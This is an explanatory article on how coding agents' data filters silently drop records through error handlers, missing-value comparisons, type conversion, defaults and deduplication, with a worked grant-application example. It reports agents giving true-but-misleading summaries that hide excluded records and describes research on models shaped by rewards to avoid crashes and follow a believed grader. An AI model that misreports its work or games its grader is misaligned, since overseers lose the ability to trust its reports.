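# How agent-written filters drop or keep records without a stated rule: error handling, missing values, type conversion, defaults and deduplication

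## What a filter does and how a record can leave it without a rule

In data work, a filter is code that takes a set of records and passes on some of them. A record is one row or item of data, such as one grant application or one hospital visit. Filters usually run early. For example, a study of adult patients starts with a filter that keeps the adults, and every later average and chart uses only the records it kept.

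The person who wants the data normally says which records to select, such as adults only or incomes below some limit. A *stated rule* is a condition for keeping or dropping records that appears in words in either the request or the description of the finished work. The code that applies the rule also has to read dates and numbers from text, handle blank cells and remove repeated entries, and any of these steps can drop a record that nobody asked to remove.

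A coding agent now often writes the filter. This is a program built around a large language model that takes a task in ordinary language, plans the work, edits files, runs commands, and then summarizes what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely follow each action, so the agent's report often becomes the main account of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a routine in which the developer hands over a task, steps away, comes back to a message, perhaps glances at the changed lines, and moves on.

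Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code. Based on a model's reading of the transcripts, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. Choosing the rule "adults with low income" is a planning decision, but deciding what happens to a row with a malformed date is an execution decision, which the agent usually makes.

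Many of the people giving these instructions are not programmers. Data analysis and writing together rose from about 10% to about 20% of the sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, and the fastest-growing occupations outside software were in management, sales and law. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, note that experienced developers prefer to inspect implementation details, while novices may rely on plain-language explanations. So whoever knows best which applicants belong in the file may well be the least likely to open the code.

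### A file of 1,000 grant applications

Suppose a file holds 1,000 grant applications, one per row, each with a submission date, an email address, an age and an income. A grants officer asks an agent to "keep applicants aged 18 or over with income below 30,000". The agent writes the following Python.

```python
import csv
from datetime import datetime
import pandas as pd

rows = []
with open("applications.csv", newline="") as f:
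    for row in csv.DictReader(f):
        try:
            row["submitted"] = datetime.strptime(row["submitted"], "%Y-%m-%d")
            row["age"] = int(row["age"] or 0)
            rows.append(row)
        except Exception:
            continue

df = pd.DataFrame(rows)
df = df.drop_duplicates(subset="email")
df["income"] = pd.to_numeric(df["income"], errors="coerce")
df = df[(df["age"] >= 18) & (df["income"] < 30000)]
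```

It then reports: "Filtered to adults with income below 30,000; 450 of 1,000 remain".

The last line of the code implements the request correctly, so a reviewer who read only that line would miss the problem in the lines above it.

The loop takes one row at a time and tries to read the submission date as year-month-day. If the text does not fit that format, Python raises an exception, the signal that an operation has failed. The line `except Exception` catches any such signal, and `continue` moves on to the next row, so the row with the odd date never reaches `rows.append(row)`. In this file, 40 applications have dates in another form, and the loop drops all of them, leaving 960. The officer did not mention dates, and neither of the two conditions uses them.

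The same loop uses `or 0` to read a blank age as 0. This step drops no records, but it gives 25 applicants of unknown age an age of 0, so they will later fail the age condition.

The code next removes duplicates by email address, which is a reasonable way to catch people who sometimes apply twice. It uses pandas, a Python library for tables. Given `subset="email"`, pandas compares rows on that column alone and by default keeps the first row in each matching group. But 31 applicants left the email field blank, and pandas treats blanks as matching, so it keeps the first of these applicants and removes the other 30. After this step, 930 applicants remain.

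The incomes are still text, so the code converts them to numbers. With `errors="coerce"`, pandas replaces any value it cannot parse with NaN ("not a number"), a marker for a missing value. This happens to 120 incomes: 70 that applicants wrote with a comma, like "28,500", and 50 that they left blank. The table still has 930 rows afterwards, so comparing row counts before and after the conversion would show no loss. Without that option, the function would have stopped with an error at the first "28,500", which would have alerted the officer to the commas.

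The last line applies the two conditions. Packt's *Comparing missing values*, part of a textbook on pandas, explains that every comparison with NaN except "not equal" is false. The 120 unreadable incomes therefore fail the test `income < 30000`. The 25 applicants with an age of 0 fail the age test. Another 335 fail because they really are under 18 or have an income of 30,000 or more. The remaining 450 go into the result.

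| Why the record left | Records | Does the stated rule give this reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Date not in year-month-day form | 40 | No |
| Blank email matched another blank email | 30 | No |
| Income unreadable as a number (70 with a comma, 50 blank) | 120 | No |
| Blank age read as 0 | 25 | No |
| Under 18, or income of 30,000 or more | 335 | Yes |
| Total | 550 | |

Each lost record in the example has a single cause, so the counts do not overlap. Of the 550 exclusions, 215 (39%) follow no stated rule. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of what real filters lose.

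Every sentence in the agent's report is true. The 450 are adults with income below 30,000, and 450 of 1,000 do remain. But a reader will conclude that the other 550 were too young or too well paid, and the code never established either for 215 of them. Inspecting the output would not help, because the problem is in the rows that were removed, and every row that remains satisfies both conditions.

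### Silent exclusion and silent retention

A *silent exclusion* is the loss of a record, without an error or warning, for a reason that no stated rule gives. All 215 losses are silent exclusions, although some of those applicants would have failed the stated rule anyway. For example, an applicant who typed "41,000" has an income above the limit, but the loss still counts as a silent exclusion because the record was dropped for its comma and not for the income. The file alone is not enough to determine how many of the 215 should have been kept, because some applicants left their age or income blank.

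Whether an exclusion is silent depends on both the code and the text that accompanies it. If the agent had added "left out 120 applications whose income could not be read as a number", the same code would have removed those 120 under a stated rule. The officer could then have objected to the rule or asked for the commas to be stripped. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman test agents that prepare data and similarly count a failure as silent exactly when no caveat accompanies the output. Their list of failure types includes "silent source drop" and "undeclared partial coverage", both similar to silent exclusion.

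They also give a hypothetical example with a much larger loss. An agent has to compute monthly returns for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from a file that lists all the member companies for a date in one comma-separated string. If the agent assumes the more common layout of one column per company, it keeps rewriting its parser and ends with no output, so the failure is visible. If it silently takes only the first company in each string, it produces a table that looks normal but follows one stock instead of the whole index.

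Other researchers define related terms by whether the result is wrong. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, use "silent errors" for plausible but incorrect outputs that arrive without any sign of failure. Most of the failed runs in their audit of one data agent ended this way. In *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a silent failure as a run that finishes without an explicit error but whose output is incorrect or incomplete in meaning. Silent exclusion is narrower than either term because it concerns only records, but broader in that it does not require a wrong answer. If the grants officer wanted only the average age of eligible applicants, the 450 might give nearly the same figure as the full eligible group.

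A reviewer can show that a filter dropped records without a stated rule using only the input, the code, and the wording of the request and summary. Showing that the output is wrong requires some idea of the correct output, so it is useful to treat the two questions separately.

The opposite fault, *silent retention*, is keeping a record that the stated rule would drop if applied to its true values, or whose true value is unknown. The grant filter does not do this, but it would if the code gave blank incomes the same fallback of 0 that it gives blank ages. The 50 blank incomes would then fall below 30,000, and any adult who had left the field empty would pass as a person with no income. Because 0 fails the condition "at least 18" but meets the condition "below 30,000", a reviewer cannot tell whether the default drops or keeps records without looking at the comparison that follows it.

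*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a plainer case, in which an agent's rationale states that it excluded trial accounts, but the query it ran includes them. This is also silent retention, but a reader can catch it by comparing the statement with the query, because the statement is false. In the grant example the statement is true, so the same check would find no mismatch. A retained record is at least still in the output, where a reviewer can look at it. However, an income of 0 looks much like a real income, and people may not grow suspicious until they see a long column of them.

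### Five idioms and where each decision sits

An idiom is a common way of writing a piece of code. The grant filter contains five relevant idioms: an error handler that skips a row, a comparison with a missing value, a conversion from text to number, a default that replaces a blank, and a deduplication step. Programmers used all of them long before coding agents existed, usually for good reasons. For example, a handler that skips bad rows lets an overnight job finish when one line in a million is corrupt. An agent can now add all five in response to a short request, and the person who made the request then reads only a one-line reply.

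*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) records runs in which the model Llama 4 Maverick assumed a wrong column name, such as `age` where the data had `AGE_YRS`. Its code checked whether the column existed, or wrapped the operation in a try block, so no exception stopped the run. The code then returned averages of 0.0 or a count of 0 customers. Those zeros are easier to notice than a believable result such as 450 out of 1,000.

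The errors in *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), which compares open-weight models on preparing data from long-running surveys, were harder to notice. The weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, wrote scripts that ran without warnings and produced well-formed variables, and only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct dataset revealed the mistakes. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, produced data that gave exactly the correct coefficients in all six regressions the researchers re-ran. The choice of model evidently matters a good deal, but a user without the correct dataset sees a script that ran cleanly in both cases.

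To judge a filter, it helps to know where each decision comes from. Some decisions are visible in the code, such as `continue`, `or 0` and `errors="coerce"`. Others come from library defaults that the agent never wrote out. The grant code contains no instruction to keep the first of several matching rows, but that default determines which one of the applicants with a blank email is kept, and sorting the file differently would keep someone else. The rest depends on the data. Neither the code nor the pandas documentation shows that 70 people typed a comma in their income, and the same conversion would lose nobody in a file without commas or blanks. A reader can learn from the code what could happen to a record, but has to check the file to count the records affected.

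In the grant example, all five idioms contribute only to dropping records. Each can also keep a record that should have been dropped, depending on how the rest of the code uses it.

| Idiom | Where the decision sits | How it can drop a record | How it can keep a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error handling | Code's text (`except`, `continue`); the data determine which rows fail | The handler skips the row | The handler lets the row through without the check that failed |
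| Comparison with a missing value | Library default (the result of comparing with NaN); the data determine which values are missing | The code keeps rows where `income < 30000` is true, and for NaN it is false | The code removes rows where `income >= 30000` is true, and for NaN that is false too |
| Type conversion | Code's text (`errors="coerce"`) or library default; the data determine which values fail to convert | An unreadable value becomes NaN and fails the next condition | An unreadable value becomes NaN and escapes a condition for removal |
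| Default for an absent value | Code's text (`or 0`) or library default; the data determine where the blanks are | The substitute fails the condition, as age 0 does | The substitute passes the condition, as income 0 would |
| Deduplication | Code's text (`subset="email"`) and library default (keep the first); the data determine which values match | Different people share a value, such as a blank email | One person applies from two addresses although a stated rule allows one application each |

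## Read the error handlers: which failures remove a record

The grant filter drops its first 40 applicants in a block of code that contains no condition about applicants. For example, the date in one of those 40 rows might be `14/03/2026`.

Python enters the `try` block and calls `strptime`, which compares the text with the pattern `%Y-%m-%d`. They don't match, so `strptime` raises a `ValueError` with a message that quotes the date and the pattern. Python skips the rest of the block, so it never reads the age or reaches `rows.append(row)`. The `except` line catches the error because it names `Exception`, the parent class of almost every error in Python. Python then discards the exception, including the message that showed why the row failed, and moves on to the next row.

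A row therefore stays in the data only if every statement in the block finishes. In effect, the handler applies the rule "exclude an applicant if anything went wrong while the program was reading the date or the age". Nobody would request that rule, because it excludes applicants for faults in the code as well as faults in the file.

| What goes wrong | Class of exception | Rows lost in this file |
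|---|---|---|
| Date in another form, such as `14/03/2026` | `ValueError` | 40 |
| Blank date, or an impossible one such as `2026-02-30` | `ValueError` | 0 |
| Age written as "forty" or "42.0" | `ValueError` | 0 |
| Column headed `Submitted` instead of `submitted` | `KeyError` | 0 (it would be all 1,000) |
| Agent writes `import datetime` instead of `from datetime import datetime` | `AttributeError` | 0 (it would be all 1,000) |

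Only the first of these occurs in the grant file. The date line fails for 40 rows. The age line never fails, because `or 0` replaces the 25 blank ages with 0 before `int` runs, and the other ages are whole numbers. Appending a row to a list does not fail either, so 1,000 − 40 = 960 rows remain. Without `or 0`, `int("")` would also raise a `ValueError`, and the loop would drop 65 rows, including the 25 applicants of unknown age whom the age test now removes.

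Mistakes that affect every row are less dangerous. If the heading were `Submitted`, the list would stay empty, and the program would stop a few lines later with an error about a missing `income` column. That's the wrong column, but somebody would at least look. A mistake that affects only some rows doesn't stop the program this way. Python checks a variable name only when it reaches the line that uses it. If the block had a separate branch for applicants from abroad, with a misspelled variable name in it, every one of those applicants would raise a `NameError`, and the handler would drop all of them and nobody else.

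### The same handler in other positions and forms

Moving the `try` outside the loop changes the loss completely, although the words stay nearly the same:

```python
try:
    for row in csv.DictReader(f):
        row["submitted"] = datetime.strptime(row["submitted"], "%Y-%m-%d")
        row["age"] = int(row["age"] or 0)
        rows.append(row)
except Exception:
    pass
```

Here the `try` is around the loop, so the first unreadable date ends the loop and the filter loses that record and every one after it. If that date were in row 201, the filter would keep 200 applications and lose 800, of which 760 have readable dates. Sorting the file differently would change these numbers. If the `try` were inside the loop, each failure would remove only one record, so a reviewer has to check the indentation as well as the handler.

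A handler can also keep records that should go. Suppose the agent had left the ages as text and wrapped the age condition itself:

```python
try:
    df = df[df["age"].astype(int) >= 18]
except Exception:
    pass
```

pandas converts the whole column in one operation, and a single blank age is enough to make it fail. The assignment then never happens, `df` stays as it was, and every applicant under 18 remains in the result. The reviewer sees a correct age condition in the code and has no sign that it never took effect.

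The difference between `continue` and `pass` matters too. `pass` does nothing, so Python carries on with whatever follows the block:

```python
for row in csv.DictReader(f):
    try:
        age = int(row["age"])
    except Exception:
        pass
    rows.append({"email": row["email"], "age": age})
```

When an applicant's age is blank, the variable `age` still holds the previous applicant's age, and the new row goes into the data with that value. The row count is right and every age is plausible. This silent retention is particularly awkward because the 25 copied ages depend on the order of the file.

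In another common form, the code moves the reading of a row into a function that returns the row on success and `None`, Python's marker for "no value", on failure. A later line removes the `None`s:

```python
parsed = [parse(row) for row in csv.DictReader(f)]
rows = [r for r in parsed if r is not None]
```

This loses the same 40 applicants, but in two steps, and the second looks like tidying up. In a larger program the two steps may be in different files. `None` may also mean something else in the same program, such as "this applicant has withdrawn", and after the cleanup nobody can tell a withdrawal from a failure. When the function returns a number, the shorter test `if r` also removes every genuine 0. A handler that returns a substitute such as 0 instead of `None` behaves like any other default.

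Some handlers log a message when they drop a record. How much that helps depends on what the message says and who reads it. "Skipping bad row" gives neither the row nor the reason. By default, Python's logging module shows only warnings and more serious messages, so a handler that uses `logging.info` usually prints nothing. Even a good warning appears where the agent ran the script, so the grants officer, who reads the summary, may not see it.

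Records can also disappear before the program has counted them. The pandas function `read_csv` normally stops with an error at a line that has too many fields, but with `on_bad_lines="skip"` it drops the line silently. In a comma-separated file, an income of `28,500` without quotation marks splits into two fields and makes the line too long. If the grant file had stored its 70 incomes with commas this way, this option would have removed all 70 applicants during reading. Any later count would have started from 930 and shown no loss. Apache Spark, a system for processing large datasets, has a similar option called `DROPMALFORMED`.

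Agents also run commands in a shell, the text interface to the operating system, and shell scripts have their own ways to hide failures. Suppose the 1,000 applications had arrived as ten files of 100:

```bash
for f in applications_*.csv; do
    python clean.py "$f" >> all.csv 2>/dev/null || true
done
```

`2>/dev/null` discards error messages. Every command ends with an exit status, a number that signals success or failure, and `|| true` turns a failure into a success. If `clean.py` stops on one of the files, the loop goes on to the next, and up to 100 applicants are missing from `all.csv`. Deleting `|| true` does not always reveal the failure, because a chain of commands such as `python clean.py a.csv | sort > out.csv` by default reports only the status of the last command, and `sort` succeeds even when it receives only part of the data.

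### Swallowed errors in one running system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs with the help of language models. In each incident, something had failed while all automatic checks continued to pass. In five of them, some layer of the software had suppressed the error or removed the information about its cause.

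One of the five involved a filter. The system ran hundreds of checks on itself, and a summary function selected those with status "fail". A check that crashed had status "error", so the function left it out, and the audit reported that every rule held. The condition `status == "fail"` looks complete to anyone who doesn't know about the third status.

In another case, an automatic tool inserted a new line into eight scripts but did not add the import that the line needed. All eight scripts raised a `NameError`. As with the wrapped age condition, a guard caught the error each time, so the script skipped the new validation step. The tests and the syntax check still passed.

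Error handling can also add false records, as it did in an incident that Wu puts in a different class. A nightly job gathered material from about 290 notes, and its logging function wrote error messages to the same output that the calling script read as data. When a request failed, the error text went into the cache in place of the missing content. A language model then wrote up the errors as an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest. The most important repair was a single redirection, `>&2`, which sends messages to the separate error stream, although failures are still hidden if a script discards that stream.

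Failed commands can also return nothing, which looks like a real result of zero. During a 60-day backup fault, the operating system denied the diagnostic tools access, so they returned empty output. The system recorded this as normal.

About 70% of the silent failures were found because a person read the output and noticed something odd. Unit tests caught almost none, partly because a fault they caught would never have become an incident. Wu runs the system and sorted the incidents with Claude, without outside annotators, so five in 22 is weak evidence about agents' code in general. The cases do show that a swallowed error can persist for days while thousands of tests pass.

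### How often AI-written code contains such handlers

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Parris built a scanner for code that hides failures. It reads source files without running them and applies 15 checks, such as whether a handler swallows an exception or whether a function reports success after a failed operation. Two of the checks need a human reviewer.

For the main comparison, Parris compared 955 files that coding agents had contributed to public projects with 955 human-written files, matched by language and approximate size. The human-written files came from a pool of 1,636, with at most four from any one project.

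| | AI-attributed files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity findings per file, all languages | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| Findings on exception handling | 263 | 185 |
| Findings on fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Findings on ambiguous return values | 30 | 32 |
| Findings on unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 |

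The AI files have 1.8 times as many high-severity findings per file as the human files, and they have more in all three languages. The difference is concentrated in exception handling. The two groups are nearly equal on fallbacks and return values, and the human files do worse on background tasks. If the scanner were simply flagging the style of AI code, the excess would probably be spread more evenly across these categories.

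An earlier pilot by Parris, with 300 files on each side, makes the Python figure look less reliable. The pilot's rates were 0.11 for AI files and 0.12 for human ones, so the ratio of more than two appeared only in the later, larger study. The exception-handling result was more consistent. The pilot had 61 findings against 43, a ratio of about 1.4, as in the larger study.

The same person proposed the hypothesis, chose the checks and wrote the scanner, and the severity ratings are rules of thumb. The matching accounts for language and size but not the code's purpose, so if agents more often write code that calls web services, their files will contain more handlers for that reason alone. Each finding marks a handler in a file, whether or not any record ever passes through it, so none of these numbers estimates how many records a filter loses.

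Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined far more code in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They ran standard code checkers on the files before and after each of 302,579 changes that AI assistants had made in 6,299 public projects. Overly broad exception handling was the most frequent problem, with 41,374 cases, or 8.5% of everything the checkers found and 14.9% of the findings in Python. In one example, from ArchiveBox, a popular tool for saving web pages, Claude Code had wrapped the loading of a data file in `except: pass`. Somebody fixed it within hours. Liu and colleagues did not run the same count on human changes, so the figures show that the problem is common in AI-written code, but not whether it is more common there than in human-written code.

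*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025) also lists poor error handling among the recurring faults in Java programs from five models, again without comparing them to human-written code. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler work for Sonar, which sells the checker they used.

The largest comparison, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), suggests the opposite. Three models each wrote their own versions of 787,562 human functions in Python, Java and C, working from descriptions of them. In Java, catching overly general exceptions is among the five most frequent faults in the human code, with about 10,000 cases, but it is not among the top five for any of the models. The AI functions are also about half as long, and Improta and colleagues think this is partly because the models leave out error handling and unusual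 cases.

This contrast is weaker than it looks. The fifth most common fault in each model's list has 6,000 to 9,000 cases, so a fault that missed the top five could still be frequent. The human Java functions are also nearly twice as long, so the rate per line could be about the same. One of the models, DeepSeek-Coder, also has about 14,000 cases of a Java command that prints an error, which programmers typically use in a handler that then lets the program continue. The difference in setting matters more. The Java models were ChatGPT 3.5 and two open models of a similar generation, and each wrote one function per description in a single attempt. The files in Parris's study came from agents, which can run their code, see it crash and change it until it finishes. This difference could explain why the results differ, though nobody has tested it directly.

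Parris ran a small trial in which a second model, MiniMax-M2, looked for such handlers in three files from a company's system where the scanner had already reported failures. The scanner had failed 7 checks in one file and 8 in another, and the model passed all of them. In the third file, the model agreed with the scanner on 5 of 7. Parris concludes that models overlook in review what they tend to write themselves. But no person judged which was correct, so the scanner may have been too strict and the model right about some of the handlers. The reported ratio of 44 scanner findings to one model finding appears to come from a folder of 28 files (222 against 5), and the model received a shortened text when it reviewed the whole project. The trial supports little more than not relying on a model's approval alone. Tests give little protection either, since error-handling code is the part of agents'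 contributions that tests most consistently miss, according to *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026).

### Why a model might write code that avoids stopping

Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a widely read October post that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions" and blamed their reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model writes many answers, a grader program scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce what scored well. The post gives an experienced programmer's impression and includes no measurements. A more mundane explanation is that models learned the habit from the code in their training data.

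Human programmers write many of these handlers too. Parris's human files contain 185 of the findings, and the human Java code has 10,000 general catches. Copying can also happen inside a project. In the system that Wu describes, one incident involved 18 pasted copies of the same error-suppressing line. But a model that only imitated its examples should write such handlers about as often as people do, so imitation alone would not explain an excess of 1.4 times. The exception would be if the training text gives extra weight to code with more handlers than ordinary projects have, such as tutorials. None of these studies looked at the training text.

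Parris, like Karpathy, suspects that training is the cause, and calls this explanation the "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that evaluators punish a crash more than a wrong or incomplete result because a crash is the most visible failure, so over many rounds the model learns to avoid crashing. This depends on how developers set the rewards, and some published rewards do penalize crashes more than wrong or incomplete results.

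In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to write fast programs. They gave −0.05 points for an answer with no usable program, 0 for one that did not compile, 0.05 for one that did not run successfully, 0.10 for one that ran but gave a wrong result, and at least 0.15 for a correct one. Under this scoring, the grant loop without a handler would crash on the first odd date and earn 0.05. With `except Exception: continue`, it would finish with 960 rows, which is wrong if the task asked for all readable applicants, and earn 0.10. If the test file contains no odd dates, both versions are correct and the handler carries no penalty.

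Even a difference of 0.05 matters, because the training method compares eight attempts at the same problem with one another. When all eight fail, the model can learn only from how the failures rank. Jing and colleagues intended this, because on hard problems a model otherwise gets no guidance until it succeeds by luck. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives the same reason for a similar scheme, in which a program earns partial credit if it runs stably but doesn't yet produce the right output.

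Jing and colleagues also trained a version that earned points only for passing, so a crash and a wrong answer scored the same. It wrote correct programs for 50.0% of the test problems, compared with 54.6% with the staged reward. When only passing earns points, an error handler raises the score only if it turns a failing program into a passing one, which can happen when the expected output leaves out the malformed lines. They did not count handlers in either version, so the results are only indirect evidence about them, and the companies behind the leading agents may use quite different rewards.

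*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, examines the mechanism more directly. To change what a model believed about its grader, the researchers trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader prefers `try` blocks with a fallback value and users prefer code that fails at once. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The more the two copies differ in the code they write, the more the model follows the grader. The researchers also tested two other style choices, quotation marks and a way of writing loops. They ran the experiment on four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

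Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model followed what they believed the grader wanted more closely than early versions did. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. So more training made the model's coding style depend more on what it believed would score well. However, the headline figure averages the three styles, and the evidence for a rise was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. The fallback style in the documents catches specific exceptions, which is milder than catching every exception. Because the beliefs were planted, the experiment doesn't show whether real graders favor handlers.

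The explanation about rewards has more evidence than the other, but that evidence is indirect. The missing test, which is fairly simple, would compare how many error handlers a model writes for the same tasks before and after its reinforcement learning, with a few malformed records in the input. Parris lists a comparison of this kind as future work.

### When skipping bad records is right

Skipping a bad record can still be the right choice. An overnight job should usually survive one corrupt line, and the person who runs it often cannot repair the record because it came from another organization. In a system that takes messages from a queue one at a time, one unreadable message at the front can hold up everything behind it. Stopping at the first failure can also cause problems. In Wu's system, a repair made a helper program pass on its failures properly, and twenty scripts that were written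 to end at the first failure then silently stopped halfway.

The objection to `except Exception: continue` is that it skips without limit and leaves no account. A loop can go on past bad records and still avoid both faults:

```python
rows, failed, total = [], [], 0
with open("applications.csv", newline="") as f:
    for row in csv.DictReader(f):
        total += 1
        try:
            submitted = datetime.strptime(row["submitted"], "%Y-%m-%d")
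        except ValueError as error:
            failed.append({**row, "reason": str(error)})
            continue
        row["submitted"] = submitted
        row["age"] = int(row["age"] or 0)
        rows.append(row)

pd.DataFrame(failed).to_csv("failed.csv", index=False)
if len(failed) > 0.01 * total:
    raise RuntimeError(f"{len(failed)} of {total} dates unreadable")
```

The handler now catches only `ValueError`, which a bad date raises. A missing column or a misspelled variable raises a different exception, so the program stops at the first row and reports the real cause. The age line is also now outside the `try` block. An age of "forty" raises a `ValueError` too, and it now stops the program instead of being treated as a bad date.

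Naming the exception would not have stopped the filter from dropping the 40 applicants, though. Their dates raise the same `ValueError` that the handler expects, so a reviewer who sees `except ValueError` should still ask where the rows go. Here they go into `failed.csv`, each with its original contents and the error message that Python would otherwise have discarded. The grants officer can open that file without reading any code, see that the dates are just in a different format, and ask the agent to accept that format.

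The last two lines stop the program when more than 1% of the rows have failed. In the grant file the share is 4%, so the officer would have received an error instead of a list of 450 names. The right limit depends on the data. With ten million records, a 1% limit would let the program drop 100,000 without raising an error. A long job should check the share as it runs instead of at the end. A limit on the total can also miss failures confined to a small group. If one regional office wrote its dates differently and sent in only eight applications, the share would be 0.8% and the program would finish normally, so only someone who opened `failed.csv` would notice that the office was missing from the result.

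## Check what each comparison does with a missing value

The largest silent loss in the grant filter involves no error, so even a careful error handler would not reveal it. Of the 930 applicants who reach the last line, 120 have NaN for income. The test `income < 30000` is false for NaN, so the filter drops these 120 along with the applicants who earn too much.

NaN is one of several markers for a missing value. The statistics language R uses NA, the database language SQL uses NULL, and pandas offers its own NA as an option. The result of a comparison depends on the marker and the tool, so the same English rule can select different people in different programs.

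### Why NaN fails a comparison

IEEE 754, the standard for arithmetic with fractional numbers on computers, provides NaN as the result of operations that have no valid answer, such as 0/0. Narwhals gives several table libraries a common interface, and its *Null/NaN handling* recommends using NaN only for such results and marking missing data with a separate null. pandas uses NaN for both, which an older edition of its *Working with missing data* explains was mostly for simplicity and speed. *Towards consistent missing value handling in Pandas* (Van den Bossche, 2019) points out that an ordinary column of whole numbers therefore cannot hold a missing value. A single blank converts the whole column to fractional numbers, so every 2 becomes 2.0.

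Under the standard, a comparison of two values has four possible outcomes: less, equal, greater or "unordered". Any comparison with NaN is unordered. `<` is true only for "less", and `>=` only for "greater" or "equal", so both are false for NaN. `==` is also false, even between two NaNs. `!=` is true for every outcome except "equal", so it is true for NaN.

Comparing a column with `np.nan` does not find its missing values. `df[df["income"] == np.nan]` returns no rows, and `df[df["income"] != np.nan]`, which looks as if it should keep only the known incomes, keeps all 930 rows. The function `isna()` does find the missing values.

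The comparison `df["income"] < 30000` produces a column of 930 true or false values, usually called a mask, and pandas keeps the rows where the mask is true. An applicant with no readable income gets the same `False` as one who earns 41,000, so the mask doesn't show who failed the rule and who couldn't be tested.

In pandas, a "not equal" condition has the opposite effect. Suppose the file also had a status column and the agent removed withdrawn applications with `df["status"] != "withdrawn"`. This would keep an applicant whose status is NaN, whereas the SQL version, `status <> 'withdrawn'`, would drop an applicant whose status is NULL.

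### Unknown as a third answer

SQL, R and pandas' NA avoid the false `False`. When one side of a comparison is missing, they return a third answer, unknown, and combine it with other conditions by these rules:

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | True |
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| False | False | False | False |
| False | Unknown | False | Unknown |
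| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

"Not" turns true into false and false into true, but leaves unknown as unknown.

pandas' *Nullable Boolean data type* gives the principle behind the table: the result is unknown only if the other input does not settle it. Take the rule "aged 18 or over and income below 30,000". A 15-year-old with a blank income fails it whatever the income is, because "false and unknown" is false. For a 40-year-old with a blank income, the answer really does depend on the missing number, so the result is unknown.

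A filter keeps only the rows whose result is true, so the 40-year-old is dropped either way. The advantage is that a reviewer can count the undecided cases before they disappear:

```python
income = df["income"].convert_dtypes()   # NaN becomes NA
mask = (df["age"] >= 18) & (income < 30000)
mask.isna().sum()                        # 120
```

Each lost record in the grant example has a single cause, so all 120 applicants are adults and all 120 results are unknown. Without `convert_dtypes()`, the last line would return 0.

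In an ordinary pandas column that mixes `True`, `False` and NaN, "NaN or true" evaluates to false, although it is true in the truth table. A rule such as "signed by a guardian, or aged 18 or over" could therefore drop an adult who left the signature box blank.

### One rule in seven tools

The next table shows what happens to a record with a missing income under three conditions. dplyr is an R package for working with tables, and "base R" means R without such packages. Polars is a newer Python alternative to pandas. Stata and SAS are statistics programs that write a missing number as a dot.

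| Tool and marker | `income < 30000` | `income >= 30000` | `not (income < 30000)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| pandas, NaN (default) | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
| pandas, NA | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| SQL `WHERE`, NULL | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Base R `df[condition, ]`, NA | Empty row | Empty row | Empty row |
| dplyr `filter()`, NA | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Polars `filter()`, null | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
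| Polars `filter()`, NaN | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| Stata `keep if`, `.` | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| SAS `where`, `.` | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |

For the grants officer's rule, most of these tools return the same 450 applicants. SAS returns 570 because it treats a missing number as lower than any real one, so the 120 applicants with missing incomes count as having an income under 30,000. An agent that translates a SAS program into Python can drop those 120 applicants even if it copies the condition exactly.

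Base R also returns 570 rows, but in 120 of them every field is NA, including the email and the age, so the officer could not tell which people those rows represent. The dplyr reference page for `filter()`, *Keep rows that match a condition*, warns about this difference.

Stata ranks a missing number above every real one. A filter for incomes below 30,000 therefore excludes people who left the field blank, but a filter for incomes of at least 30,000 includes them. Polars also ranks NaN above every real number, but it does not do this with null, its normal marker for missing data. A Polars column can contain NaN if, for instance, the program divided a household income of 0 by a household size of 0.

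Polars and pandas also differ when a filter compares two columns. The Polars documentation gives an example with seven rows, four of them complete, and keeps the rows where one column differs from the other. An ordinary `!=` keeps three rows, because any comparison with a null is unknown. The documentation advises people coming from pandas to use `ne_missing` for the behaviour they are used to, which keeps five. But pandas with NaN would keep six, because it treats two missing values as different from each other, while `ne_missing` treats them as equal. Someone who follows the advice can therefore still lose a record when moving a filter from pandas to Polars.

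The pandas rows in the table apply to version 3.1.0, from October 2026, and the dplyr row to version 1.2.0, from February 2026. The ranking of NaN in Polars comes from its 2024 documentation. The rules for SQL, base R, Stata and SAS are decades old. Anyone unsure about an installed version can run the condition on three records, with incomes of 10,000, 50,000 and missing, and see which ones it keeps.

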